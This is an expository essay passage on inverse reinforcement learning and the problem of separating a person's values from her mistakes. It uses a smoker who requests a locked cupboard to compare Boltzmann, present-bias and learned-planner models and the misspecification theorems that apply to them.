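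A more serious objection to the conjecture is that a sensible decomposition could be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the policy. Neither theorem rules this out. Suppose the smoker's brain holds something like a reward function and runs something like a planner on it. The shortest program for her behaviour might then do the same, and every degenerate decomposition would need to contain that program plus some extra code. In the invented example, the sensible decomposition would have a complexity of about 1,000 bits and each degenerate one 1,010, so simplicity would favour the sensible one over each of them by about 1,000 to 1.

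The best reply is that a sensible decomposition determines both what she does and how mistaken she is in every situation, so its program must be at least about as long as the shortest program that produces both. Including a measure of her mistakes adds little to that length only if a short calculation can derive it from her behaviour, and nobody has such a calculation.

The reviewer who worried about the constant also questioned this point. The draft assumed that the measure of her mistakes adds more than five times the constant to the complexity of her policy. The reviewer thought that the assumption was unjustified and that the number five was chosen to make the proof work, but found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the score. The final version drops the condition and states the claim as a conjecture. This is fair, because the reply makes the claim likely, but someone who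 expects neuroscience to find a clean split between wanting and planning has a reason to doubt it.

Another reviewer objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour and contains no experiments. Experiments could provide evidence for or against the conjecture, but not the theorems. The same reviewer pointed out that existing IRL methods perform well enough in practice without any guarantee of finding the true reward. They can do so when the goal is to match someone who is good at the task. Matching behaviour is not enough for the smoker's assistant, which has to decide whether to help her do something other than what she does now.

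### Attempts to repair the argument from simplicity

An observer could specifically rule out the three degenerate decompositions. Simplicity would then favour close variants of them, such as a greedy decomposition that gives her a reward of 2 on Tuesdays and 1 on other days for doing what she actually does.

Another fix is to count computing time as well as program length. The greedy decomposition is short but slow. Its reward function has to run her policy to see whether an act matches, and its planner checks every act open to her, so if she has eight, it runs the policy eight times. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that count time. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the program length, so running the policy eight times adds only about three bits. The other adds the running time itself, so the penalty could be enormous.

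Neither measure penalises the indifferent decomposition, since its planner runs the policy once and never evaluates the reward function. For the greedy decomposition, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a trick in which the planner has access to the reward function's code. If the code only checks whether an act matches a policy, the planner extracts the policy and runs it once.

Limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't help, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Limiting only the reward function's complexity fails too, because a reward of zero everywhere is the simplest possible. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate decompositions. But an observer could use the indifferent decomposition for weekdays and the greedy one for weekends, which puts part of the person's policy in the planner and part in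 the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that similar tricks defeat many other measures, but they don't prove it.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argues that even if she tells the assistant she wants to quit, her statement isn't evidence against an account in which she is always rational and wants to smoke. That account can treat her words as further acts, chosen for their effects, like the speeches of a dishonest politician. It remains among the simplest explanations even after the observer also considers the behaviour of every other human being.

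Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, raised a different difficulty after a talk by Armstrong. In the model, a preference can be anything that affects a decision, whereas in ordinary use a person who prefers something is more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that value learning needs the richer notion, but thought adding such structure still leaves far too many possibilities. The degenerate decompositions support his view. Filan's requirement excludes the indifferent planner and the one that picks the lowest reward, but it allows the greedy planner, which always chooses what she prefers. The requirement is also an assumption about what preferences are, so an observer who adopts it is no longer relying on simplicity alone.

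The same argument could be made against trusting simple laws in physics, but physicists have evidence that the smoker's observer lacks. They explain events by laws and starting conditions, and that division also has degenerate versions. The starting conditions could be empty, and the "laws" could be a list of everything that ever happens. For pure prediction, the list is as accurate as any simple law. But physicists also want to know what would have happened from a different start, and the list doesn't show that. They can run an experiment from many starting conditions and see the same laws at work each time, whereas the observer sees the smoker's planner at work on only one reward function.

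Simplicity is still useful to an observer who has already decided that some of her acts are mistakes. If the observer puts the harm of each cigarette at 18, one formula for discounting the future explains what she does in both the morning and the evening. Putting the harm at 5 requires a special rule about sore throats, so the first account is probably a little shorter. But an account in which she makes no mistakes may be shorter than either. In that account, she values smoking in the evening and locked cupboards in the morning, and always acts accordingly.

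## The model of the human that each method assumes

Engineers who infer rewards from behaviour, as they did for Google Maps routes, get an answer because they choose a planner before looking at the data. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that most IRL methods use one of three planners, all of which describe a person who chooses well apart from some randomness. An engineer who adopts one of them has decided, often without noticing, which of a smoker's acts are mistakes.

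These planners can be random, so from here on a policy gives the probability of each action. The smoker lights up with probability 0.8 on any evening when the cupboard is open, and she has asked for the lock on all ten mornings.

### A person who always chooses the best act

IRL began with a flawless planner. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that a person can expect if she takes act *a* in situation *s* and chooses perfectly afterwards. The planner is then:

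Choose the act *a* with the highest Q(s, a)

This planner never counts what she does as a mistake, so if she sometimes smokes and sometimes doesn't in the same situation, both acts must be best. Their Q values are then equal, which means she doesn't care whether she smokes. Her morning requests are consistent with this, because someone who is indifferent to smoking has no reason to mind a locked cupboard. An assistant built on this planner would rate giving her the key and withholding it as equally good. An engineer can avoid that conclusion by supposing that the evenings differ in some way that matters to her, but then has to say how.

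When many reward functions fit the behaviour, the engineer also needs a way to choose among them. Rawat and Rust describe how Ng and Russell picked the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A later version required a wider margin over alternatives that differed more from the observed behaviour. The engineer uses the margin for convenience, and it isn't evidence of how strongly the person feels. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are too noisy to clearly beat the alternatives, and that an engineer's list of what might matter always leaves something out.

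### Boltzmann rationality

The usual way to allow for noise is *Boltzmann rationality*, which has people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(a | s) = exp(λ Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(λ Q(s, b)), summed over all available acts *b*

The noise parameter λ measures how reliably she picks the better act. (Papers usually write it as β, which here stands for the discount factor.) At λ = 0 she picks at random, and as λ grows her choices approach those of the flawless planner. Her mistakes are random, and she makes fewer of them when more is at stake.

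With only two acts, the odds that she smokes depend on the gap between their Q values:

P(smoke) / P(not smoke) = exp(λ × gap)

She smokes on eight evenings in ten, so the odds are 4 to 1 and λ × gap = ln 4, or about 1.39. We can infer only this product from her behaviour, not λ or the gap separately.

| λ | Gap | What she wants | Which evenings are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | To smoke | The two when she doesn't |
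| 0.1 | 13.9 | To smoke, ten times as much | The two when she doesn't |
| −1 | −1.39 | Not to smoke | The eight when she does |

Engineers always make λ positive. This excludes the perverse smoker, but it also means that whatever a person does most often in a situation must be what she wants there. The choice therefore settles the disagreement between the two observers before anyone looks at the data, because it rules out the view that her evening smoking is a lapse.

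Her requests for the lock each morning show that something is wrong with this model. Suppose she knows that she will smoke with probability 0.8 if the cupboard stays open. If she wants to smoke, an open cupboard is worth 0.8 × gap more to her than a locked one. The odds against her asking for the lock on any given morning are then exp(0.8 × ln 4), or about 3 to 1, so the probability of ten requests in ten mornings is roughly one in a million. These odds stay the same if every sign is reversed, both in how she plans and in how she acts.

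An engineer could make the model fit by adding a reward for the request itself, as if the person enjoyed making resolutions. But it would fit only because the engineer had put the behaviour it was meant to explain into the reward function.

Boltzmann rationality is nevertheless the standard choice. In cooperative IRL, a 2016 proposal by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person may therefore act to teach the robot, for example by exaggerating a movement to make its purpose clear. The robot still needs a model of how the person chooses what to show it, and a 2017 version by Jaime Fisac and colleagues used the Boltzmann formula for this.

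Researchers apply the formula to speech as well. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a model of politeness in which a speaker weighs being informative, being kind and how she comes across, and picks her words with Boltzmann noise. People who were trying to be both informative and kind tended to describe a very bad cake as "not amazing". The model treats this phrase as a good compromise between things the speaker values. Someone else might say that the speaker values honesty but lost her nerve, but the model cannot represent that kind of mistake.

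### Training on comparisons

The same formula underlies a common way of training chatbots. People see two answers to a question and say which is better, and engineers fit a reward to their verdicts with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and λ = 1. If 80 per cent of the verdicts favour answer A, A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's. The engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well on the fitted reward.

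If 80 per cent of choices favour A, the model infers a reward gap of 1.39, whether every rater prefers A and slips one time in five, or eight raters in ten firmly prefer A and the other two firmly prefer B. It treats both cases as noise around a single reward, although the two dissenters in the second case made no mistake. It also treats a shared mistake as a preference. If four raters in five choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher reward, and adding more raters with the same weakness would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

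Engineers sometimes adjust the formula. Paul Christiano and colleagues, who used comparisons to train simulated robots in 2017, assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the options are very different. This makes the noise more realistic, but it still assumes that people don't tend to err in the same direction.

### Random errors or unseen reasons

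Economists reached nearly the same formula by assuming that people make no mistakes. In a *dynamic discrete choice* model, a person's reward for an act is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) stands for everything that matters to her that the observer can't see. She always picks the best act, taking later consequences into account. Rust's 1987 study concerned a man who decided when to replace the engines of a city's buses. He sometimes replaced one engine and kept another with the same mileage, and Rust attributed the difference to things the man could see that weren't in the records.

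If the unseen part follows a bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution, the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each act, with λ = 1/σ, where σ measures how widely the unseen reasons vary. The smoker's two evenings without a cigarette then need not be mistakes, because she may have had a cold or her friend with asthma may have come round.

On a third interpretation, used in *maximum causal entropy* IRL, the person maximises her reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable her choices are. Rawat and Rust point out that it isn't clear why anybody would want this bonus. Ziebart and colleagues introduced it to select the most random policy that matches certain averages in the data, because choosing that policy requires the fewest assumptions beyond what the data show. On that view, the randomness expresses the observer's caution and need not describe the person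 at all. The method can still predict well. An early version correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes that Ziebart's group had held back for testing.

An assistant that wants to help has to know which interpretation is right. Take λ = 1 and a gap of 1.39, and compare what each evening is worth to the smoker, on average, with never smoking:

| | Her own choices | Smoking every evening |
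|---|---|---|
| The two evenings without a cigarette are errors | 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 | 1.39 |
| She had unseen reasons on those evenings | ln(1 + 4) = 1.61 | 1.39 |

Both interpretations give her the same 80 per cent. But an assistant that pressed a cigarette on her every night would improve her life by 0.28 an evening if she was making errors, and make it worse by 0.22 if she had reasons.

The methods also differ in how they treat her future choices. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a probability for each reward function and updates it as data come in. It uses the Boltzmann formula for a person's current choice, but the Q values in the formula are calculated as if she will choose perfectly from then on. The discrete choice and entropy models allow for randomness in her later choices too. In the Bayesian IRL model, she can slip tonight but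 never expects to slip tomorrow, so she would have no reason to guard against it by giving somebody a key.

### Present bias and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues build specific human failings into the planner. In their model, a person still chooses with Boltzmann noise, but she values each act according to her own beliefs and discounts rewards more the further away they are. She can therefore make a mistake by giving in to something close at hand, acting on a false belief, or slipping at random.

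The simplest form of shrinking is *present bias*, in which everything that isn't immediate counts for less by the same factor. Suppose an evening cigarette gives the smoker 10 units of pleasure at once and 15 of harm later, and she halves whatever comes later. In the evening she compares 10 with 7.5, so smoking looks like a gain of 2.5. In the morning both the pleasure and the harm lie ahead, so she compares 5 with 7.5 and sees a loss of 2.5. Without the halving, the harm exceeds the pleasure by 5.

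| | Seen in the evening | Seen in the morning | With the distortion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 15, later effects halved | +2.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Harm of 5, tripled by morning alarm | +5 | −5 | +5 |
| Harm of 15 that she believes to be 5 | +5 | +5 | −5 |

The false belief in the last row explains why she smokes in the evening, but not why she asks for the lock in the morning. If she thought the harm was only 5, she would think so in the morning too and wouldn't ask for the lock. An engineer could let the belief change during the day, so that she expects a harm of 15 in the morning and 5 at night. A doctor could then say which belief about her lungs is more accurate, but not how much she minds the damage. An assistant could also test for a false belief by showing her the medical figures. If she understood them and her behaviour didn't change, ignorance of those facts would not be the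 explanation.

Present bias explains her requests much better than plain Boltzmann rationality does. If Boltzmann noise is added to present bias so that she smokes on eight evenings in ten, the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of a request on any given morning. Ten requests in a row then have a probability of about one in seventeen, compared with about one in a million under the plain model. The ten requests are therefore 4⁸, or about 65,000, times as likely under present bias.

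They don't favour it over the account in the middle row, that of the observer who thinks she likes smoking. The evening gain and the morning loss are both twice as large in that account, so half the λ gives exactly the same probabilities. The record excludes the simplest model but leaves two others, one in which a cigarette makes her 5 worse off and one in which it makes her 5 better off.

Within a single account, the data can narrow the values down. If she halves later effects and foresees what she will do, her behaviour in the evenings shows that the harm is below 20, and her behaviour in the mornings shows that it is above 10. If the factor is not a half, the upper limit moves but the lower one doesn't. Everyone who accepts the present-bias account therefore agrees that the cigarette's harm outweighs its benefit once the bias is removed.

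The request for a lock also shows that the smoker must at least partly foresee giving in. Evans and colleagues call people who foresee this *sophisticated*, and distinguish them from *naive* people, who expect their later selves to share their present view. In the morning, a naive smoker who disapproves of smoking expects to disapprove in the evening too, so she has no reason to ask for a lock. An engineer who assumed the smoker was naive would have to explain the request some other way, and might decide that she likes locked cupboards.

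### Whether the undiscounted figure is her real interest

Someone who accepts the present-bias account still has three figures for the same cigarette: +2.5, −2.5 and −5. Treating −5 as its real worth to the smoker is a further choice. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, whose work around 1999 made the model popular, judged people's welfare from this long-run point of view. The argument for it is that the halving depends on what happens to be near, so it looks like a distortion rather than an opinion about cigarettes. Even while smoking at nine in the evening, the smoker would prefer not to smoke tomorrow.

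Other economists who study welfare when choices conflict, including Douglas Bernheim, doubt that the distant view is the accurate one. A person planning from a distance isn't tempted, but she may fail to appreciate a pleasure she can't yet feel. The model would look the same if the evening self saw the cigarette correctly and the morning self cared too little about tonight. Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that an analyst should call one option better than another only if the person never chooses the worse one when both are available. The smoker sometimes chooses each, depending on the hour, so their rule gives the assistant no answer about the cupboard. They let an analyst set aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding, but someone must again decide which choices those are.

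Schelling's suggestion that she is several individuals in turn doesn't help here either, because one individual gains 2.5 from the cigarette and the other loses 2.5.

### What a wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much damage a wrong planner does. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead:

V(s) = max over acts of the expected value of [reward now + β × V(next situation)]

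Each bias changes one part of the Bellman equation. If noisy choice replaces the max, the person is Boltzmann-rational. If she distorts the chances of reaching each next situation, she is an optimist or has an illusion of control. If she counts losses more heavily than gains, she is loss-averse, and if her discount factor β is too small, she is short-sighted. The researchers simulated people with each bias acting in small artificial environments, and scored an observer by the probability it finally gave to the true reward function.

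An observer that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one farther away. An observer that assumes she has seen both infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

When the observer knew the bias, however, it could often infer values more easily from biased people than from unbiased ones. Chan and colleagues found that every type of bias except the one modelled on loss aversion improved the inference at some strength. In a driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them. The observer's average penalty was 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 for guessing at random. With a driver who planned only three steps ahead,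 the penalty fell to 0.690, which corresponds to assigning the true reward function a probability of about one half.

The smoker shows why this happens. If she had no bias, she wouldn't smoke, and an observer would learn only that the harm exceeds the pleasure of 10. Because she gives later effects half their weight and smokes, an observer who knows this also learns that the harm is less than 20.

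The observer didn't need to know the bias exactly. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and one model of short-sightedness could stand in for another. This is encouraging for an engineer who knows that the smoker is present-biased but is unsure whether the factor is 0.5 or 0.4. It doesn't help an engineer who is unsure whether she has present bias or morning alarm, because the two biases lead to opposite conclusions about whether she values the same cigarette.

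All the people in these experiments were simulated. The researchers explain that real people have a mixture of biases, some not yet discovered, and that nobody could score the observer's inferences about them. The experimenters would have to infer a volunteer's true reward function from what she did or said, using assumptions about her biases that might be wrong.

### What the misspecification theorems prove

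*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the planner an observer assumes and the one the person has. Skalse and Abate worked out which mismatches are harmless. They suppose the observer has unlimited data and finds a reward function that the assumed planner would turn into the observed policy. They ask whether this reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, under a stricter test, ranks all policies in the same order.

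| Assumed planner | Mismatches that leave the best policies right | Mismatches that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any planner that gives every act some chance and the best acts the highest | Only a wrong λ, if the true one is positive |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

By the theorem in the Boltzmann row, a person can depart from the formula in many ways and the observer will still learn what is best for her, as long as she does the best thing most often. In the evening, the smoker meets this condition only if smoking is what she really wants. If her smoking is a lapse, her most frequent act is the wrong one and the guarantee doesn't apply. The two observers would have to agree on whether it is a lapse before either could use the theorem.

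Assuming the wrong λ multiplies every inferred reward by the same number, so it leaves their ranking unchanged, but only if the person's choices are equally noisy throughout. If someone chooses carefully at work but carelessly when tired in the evening, an observer who assumes a single λ will misjudge how much she cares about her job compared with her evenings.

The requirement that every action has a nonzero probability matters less. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment of the same theorems, says that many reasonable algorithms should work without it.

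None of the three planners tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, provided that actions affect what happens next. On the paper's scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 means that they are opposites. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had thought that a slightly wrong discount factor would probably give a similar reward function.

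The cause is that behaviour does not determine rewards that cancel from one step to the next. Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95. A loss of 9,500 now and a gain of 10,000 one step later then cancel, because 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500. The observer can add this pair to the inferred rewards without changing the predicted behaviour. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.9, the later gain is worth only 9,000 to her now, so the pair is a loss of 500. The observer could equally have reversed the pair's signs, for a gain of 500, or made the pair a thousand times larger. In each case the assumed planner fits her behaviour perfectly.

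A sensible observer would not infer enormous rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the allowed reward functions might avoid the problem, but the limits must not exclude the true one. The theorem therefore describes the worst case without such limits, and it doesn't predict the error of an ordinary method on ordinary data. But it does mean that much of a successful method's accuracy must come from its designers' assumptions about rewards.

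Another of their theorems shows that, for planners whose output varies smoothly with the rewards, including the Boltzmann planner, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can make the inferred reward function almost the opposite of the true one. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the scale used to compare reward functions ignores how strongly a person feels. Suppose someone smokes on 50.1 per cent of evenings. With λ = 1, her gap is +0.004. If the observer's records show 49.9 per cent, the inferred gap is −0.004. The scale treats these as complete opposites, but a person whose true gap is 0.004 loses almost nothing if the assistant gets it wrong. The earlier smoker's 80 per cent is far from 50 per cent, where the sign flips.

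The smoker's discounting is a more serious concern, and Skalse and Abate left hyperbolic discounting for further work. Suppose an observer sees her only in the evenings, and knows that the pleasure of smoking is 10 and that smoking then looks to her like a net gain of 2.5. The discounted harm must be 7.5. If she multiplies later effects by 0.5, the full harm is 15 and the cigarette leaves her 5 worse off. If she multiplies them by 0.9, the full harm is about 8.3 and the cigarette leaves her 1.7 better off. The observer can rule out 0.9 only by seeing her in the mornings too, because with that factor smoking would also look like a gain to her at breakfast.

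### Which predictions survive

Economists who use discrete choice models often want to predict what people will do under a new tax or law, which doesn't always require knowing what people value. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknown numbers in a model with ten situations and two acts, covering the person's rewards, her beliefs about what each act leads to, and her discount factor. Her policy supplies only ten numbers from which to infer them.

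Economists fill the gap with assumptions. They often fix the discount factor in advance. They assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which rules out, without checking, that a smoker underrates the harm of smoking. They also assume they know the reward for one act in every situation, such as zero for walking away. If that assumption is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong rewards.

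A reward function always fits a person's behaviour if the reward for each act equals the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the smoker's evenings, this gives ln 0.8, or −0.22, for smoking and ln 0.2, or −1.61, for not smoking. The difference is again 1.39, and the discrete choice planner reproduces her policy exactly. This combination of planner and reward function is a noisy version of the greedy decomposition, which rewards people for whatever they do.

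Some predictions are correct even with a reward function like that, and others aren't. The equations in Rawat and Rust imply that a prediction's accuracy depends on whether the change lasts, whether it alters the consequences of actions, and how much the economist already knows.

| Change | What the economist must know | Does the prediction survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A surprise surcharge on tonight's cigarette only | How much the surcharge matters to her compared with the gap | Yes, without her rewards, beliefs or discount factor |
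| A permanent surcharge | Also her discount factor and her beliefs | Yes, if those are right and nothing else changes |
| A new kind of cigarette, or a lock | Also which of the fitting reward functions is hers | Not in general |

Suppose that the surcharge on one evening matters to her as much as 1 unit of reward, and that λ = 1. The gap falls from 1.39 to 0.39, and the probability that she smokes falls from 80 to about 60 per cent. The economist can work this out from the 80 per cent alone, because her future is the same as before. A permanent surcharge also makes it more expensive to be addicted next month, so its effect tonight depends on how much she cares about next month and what she believes about addiction. If the economist has those right, the differences between the reward functions that fit her behaviour still cancel. They no longer cancel when a change affects what her acts lead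 to.

Rawat and Rust describe an example of this from Justin Fu and colleagues, who used a simulated four-legged robot. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a method that mixed up the reward with the workings of the robot's body failed completely, while a method that separated them let the robot learn to crawl. The proof that the second method separates them correctly requires that the outcome of each act is certain and that rewards depend only on the situation, not on the act. A smoker whose pleasure comes from the act of smoking doesn't satisfy the second condition.

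Travel researchers have the same difficulty. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review models of how people choose routes and plan their days, and warn that a reward can reproduce today's traffic without predicting what drivers will do after a toll or a road closure. A flexible reward can fit behaviour whose real cause the model has left out. If a driver never uses a certain bridge because she doesn't know it exists, the fitted reward may show a dislike of bridges. Similarly, the smoker's 1.39 may partly reflect the absence of nicotine gum in the house.

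Tran and colleagues also separate two kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. Predicting journeys that the researchers held back shows that a model can predict similar journeys. To show that it has recovered what travellers want, researchers need an intervention, or data for which they already know the true reward. Tran and colleagues found that evidence from real interventions was still limited, but there are good examples elsewhere. In a 2006 study cited by Rawat and Rust, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a discrete choice model to families that had not received a school subsidy in Mexico and accurately predicted the behaviour of families that had.

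Rawat and Rust also describe an economic study of professional tennis players, who don't always serve where it would help them most. Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win, inferred what they must believe about their chances, and attributed the poor choices to false beliefs. They could infer beliefs rather than goals because nobody disputes what a server wants. Rawat and Rust note that economists and machine-learning researchers have done relatively little on the harder case, in which an observer must find out what people want while also working out whether they choose badly because they can't find the best act or because they believe something false.

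## Supplying the missing assumptions from other evidence

People separate one another's wants from their mistakes all the time, and they often agree about which is which. Almost everyone who hears about anchoring, for example, calls it a mistake rather than concluding that shoppers value paying prices close to a number they have just heard. Yet the theorems about behaviour apply to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation and do more than favour simple explanations. They call these *normative assumptions*.

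A normative assumption favours one decomposition over another that produces the same policy. For example, "Whatever she decides at breakfast is not a mistake" supports the observer who thinks the smoker wants to quit, although both observers predict the same cigarettes. Armstrong's blog post on regret, *Normative assumptions*, describes two equivalent ways to use such an assumption in a calculation. It can change the observer's starting probabilities, or it can make a further change whenever a certain kind of evidence comes in. Suppose that two decompositions start at odds of 1 to 1 and that the smoker sighs after a cigarette. Both predicted the sigh, so the odds should not change. An observer who also assumes that sighs reveal disappointment might move them to 3 to 1.

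Armstrong regards these assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function. On this view they can't be true or false, and we can only ask whether we are happy with the values they give us. A reader of the post replied that this takes one side in an old dispute in moral philosophy. Someone on the other side could say that the smoker really does want one thing or the other, and that an assumption which gives the wrong answer is false even if no observation could show this. They would still agree with Armstrong that watching her for longer won't reveal what she wants.

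People may get these assumptions from their own biology. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) suggests that humans have built-in expectations about how behaviour relates to preferences. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* calls this kind of built-in capacity "empathy machinery", and argues that an AI without it would find it simpler to assume that everyone is rational. Children may also learn these assumptions from adults. A parent who explains that someone is "only shouting because he's tired" is labelling the shouting as a mistake. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) compares normative assumptions to the labelled examples used to train machine-learning systems. But the child has to trust the parent's labels, so teaching can pass on an assumption without explaining where it came from.

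Engineers could try to write the assumptions down. For example, Gorman and Armstrong suggest the assumption that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They suspect that programmers often add such assumptions unknowingly when they correct "obvious errors" in their data. A complete list would be far too complex to write by hand, so an AI would have to get most of it from somewhere else.

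### Learning how a person plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but an AI that attributes her behaviour to a bias towards immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

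To avoid choosing a bias in advance, the researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner. Given a map of a small grid with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties, the network produced the probability of each move. To learn how a person plans, they kept the rewards fixed and adjusted the network until its moves matched hers. They could also keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards to find out what she wants.

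The six people were simulated. One chose perfectly and one saw only nearby rewards. One was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and another was underconfident. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, and only one of these foresaw its own temptations. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. To score a method, the researchers planned perfectly with the rewards it had inferred and measured the share of the available reward that this plan would collect.

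| Where the planner comes from | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Started near perfect rationality, then adjusted together with the rewards | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Learned from scratch together with the rewards | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assumed to be perfect | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
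| Exact calculation instead of a network, assuming near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Learning from scratch was almost worthless for inferring what the person wanted, because nothing ruled out a planner that pursues the opposite of what it values. But it made the best predictions when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards. It correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of a perfect chooser's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started with a near-rational planner. An engineer who chose a method by its predictions would therefore have chosen the one that was worst at inferring what the person wanted.

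The two successful methods beat both standard assumptions on average, but mostly because they didn't need to know in advance whether a person's choices were noisy. For people whose choices weren't noisy, assuming a perfect planner did just as well. An exact calculation did better still for these people, including the biased ones, so Shah and colleagues concluded that a network loses more from its imprecision than it gains from learning the bias. Their results for noisy people are less discouraging, because there the exact calculation used the wrong planner and its score fell by half.

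The smoker most resembles the noisy people who discount hyperbolically. For them, known rewards raised the score to about 98.6 per cent. The Boltzmann assumption and starting near rationality both gave about 76, so starting near rationality didn't help with temptation. The network also learned more from these people than from a perfect chooser, for whom it scored 86.9. An example from Chan and colleagues shows how this can happen. A rational walker keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer can tell which it is.

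Known rewards are therefore the most promising of these sources, but someone has to supply them. An engineer might use the smoker's train journeys, assuming that anybody running along a platform wants to catch the train. If the smoker often leaves home too late, the network could learn that she gives too little weight to later consequences, and apply this to her smoking. Nobody is likely to dispute the assumption about trains, so it's a much better starting point than an assumption about smoking.

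Applying the lesson to cigarettes also requires assuming that she plans the same way in both cases. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may have different habits of thought for different tasks. Their simulated people planned the same way in every grid, but a real woman might be on time for every train and still give in whenever she wants a cigarette.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies people whose choices look foolish because they forget things. Someone who searches three unlikely rooms for her phone may be acting sensibly on a false memory of where she left it. In the paper's simulation, a person sees an object and then has to walk to the matching arm of a T-shaped maze, but her memory decays on the way. From fewer than 100 steps, an observer could work out how good her memory was, and an assistant could use this to decide whether she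 needed a hint or direct advice.

The observer in that simulation already knew the layout of the maze, how memories generally decay, and the person's goal. With the goal fixed, a wrong turn had to be a failure of memory. If the observer had not known the goal, the same turn could have meant she preferred the other arm. Observers can use the method to find out how a person falls short of a goal that she and they agree on, but the smoker's observers have no such goal to start from.

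Another idea is to derive the planner from evolution. Many biases may be sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy, at least in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an observer could in theory learn what human planners are like this way. They object that it seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals roughly match what evolution selects for. People who use contraception are a counterexample to that assumption.

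### What people say about themselves

An assistant could also just ask. Armstrong began with statements of regret, in the everyday sense of being sorry about something, because people rely on them so heavily when they explain their own mistakes. His example is someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal chances, and then says whether she is happy with it. She says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the phone. Her reward function has four parts:

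- α is how much more she values the sword than the phone.
- β is how much she likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever she received.
- γ is how much more she likes saying "happy" if she has the sword.
- δ is how much more she likes saying "happy" if she has the phone.

If she is rational, her words imply that β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0. They imply nothing about α, because she didn't choose the present and an observer without further assumptions can treat her words only as noises she likes making. If the observer also assumes that people express regret truthfully, then α ≥ 0, so she prefers the sword.

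Even then, she might be perverse. She might want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail so badly that she tells the truth. Armstrong's remedy is to consider her actions as well as her words. Suppose she also tries to get the sword, and does the same with many other presents. A planner that is sound about getting things and perverse about discussing them would fit this behaviour, but it needs extra rules. The ordinary account is now simpler, but the observer could not make that comparison before deciding what her words mean.

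The smoker often regrets her cigarettes the next morning, so this assumption supports the observer who thinks she wants to quit. The other observer would reply that she says so out of guilt. People do express feelings they don't have, especially when they open a present in front of a relative they love. Armstrong agrees that the truth of such statements depends on context in a complicated way. He also agrees that this undoes much of the progress, because an observer can dismiss any statement that conflicts with their interpretation as an exception. A reader added that if someone regretted every choice she made, her regret would reveal nothing about what she wanted.

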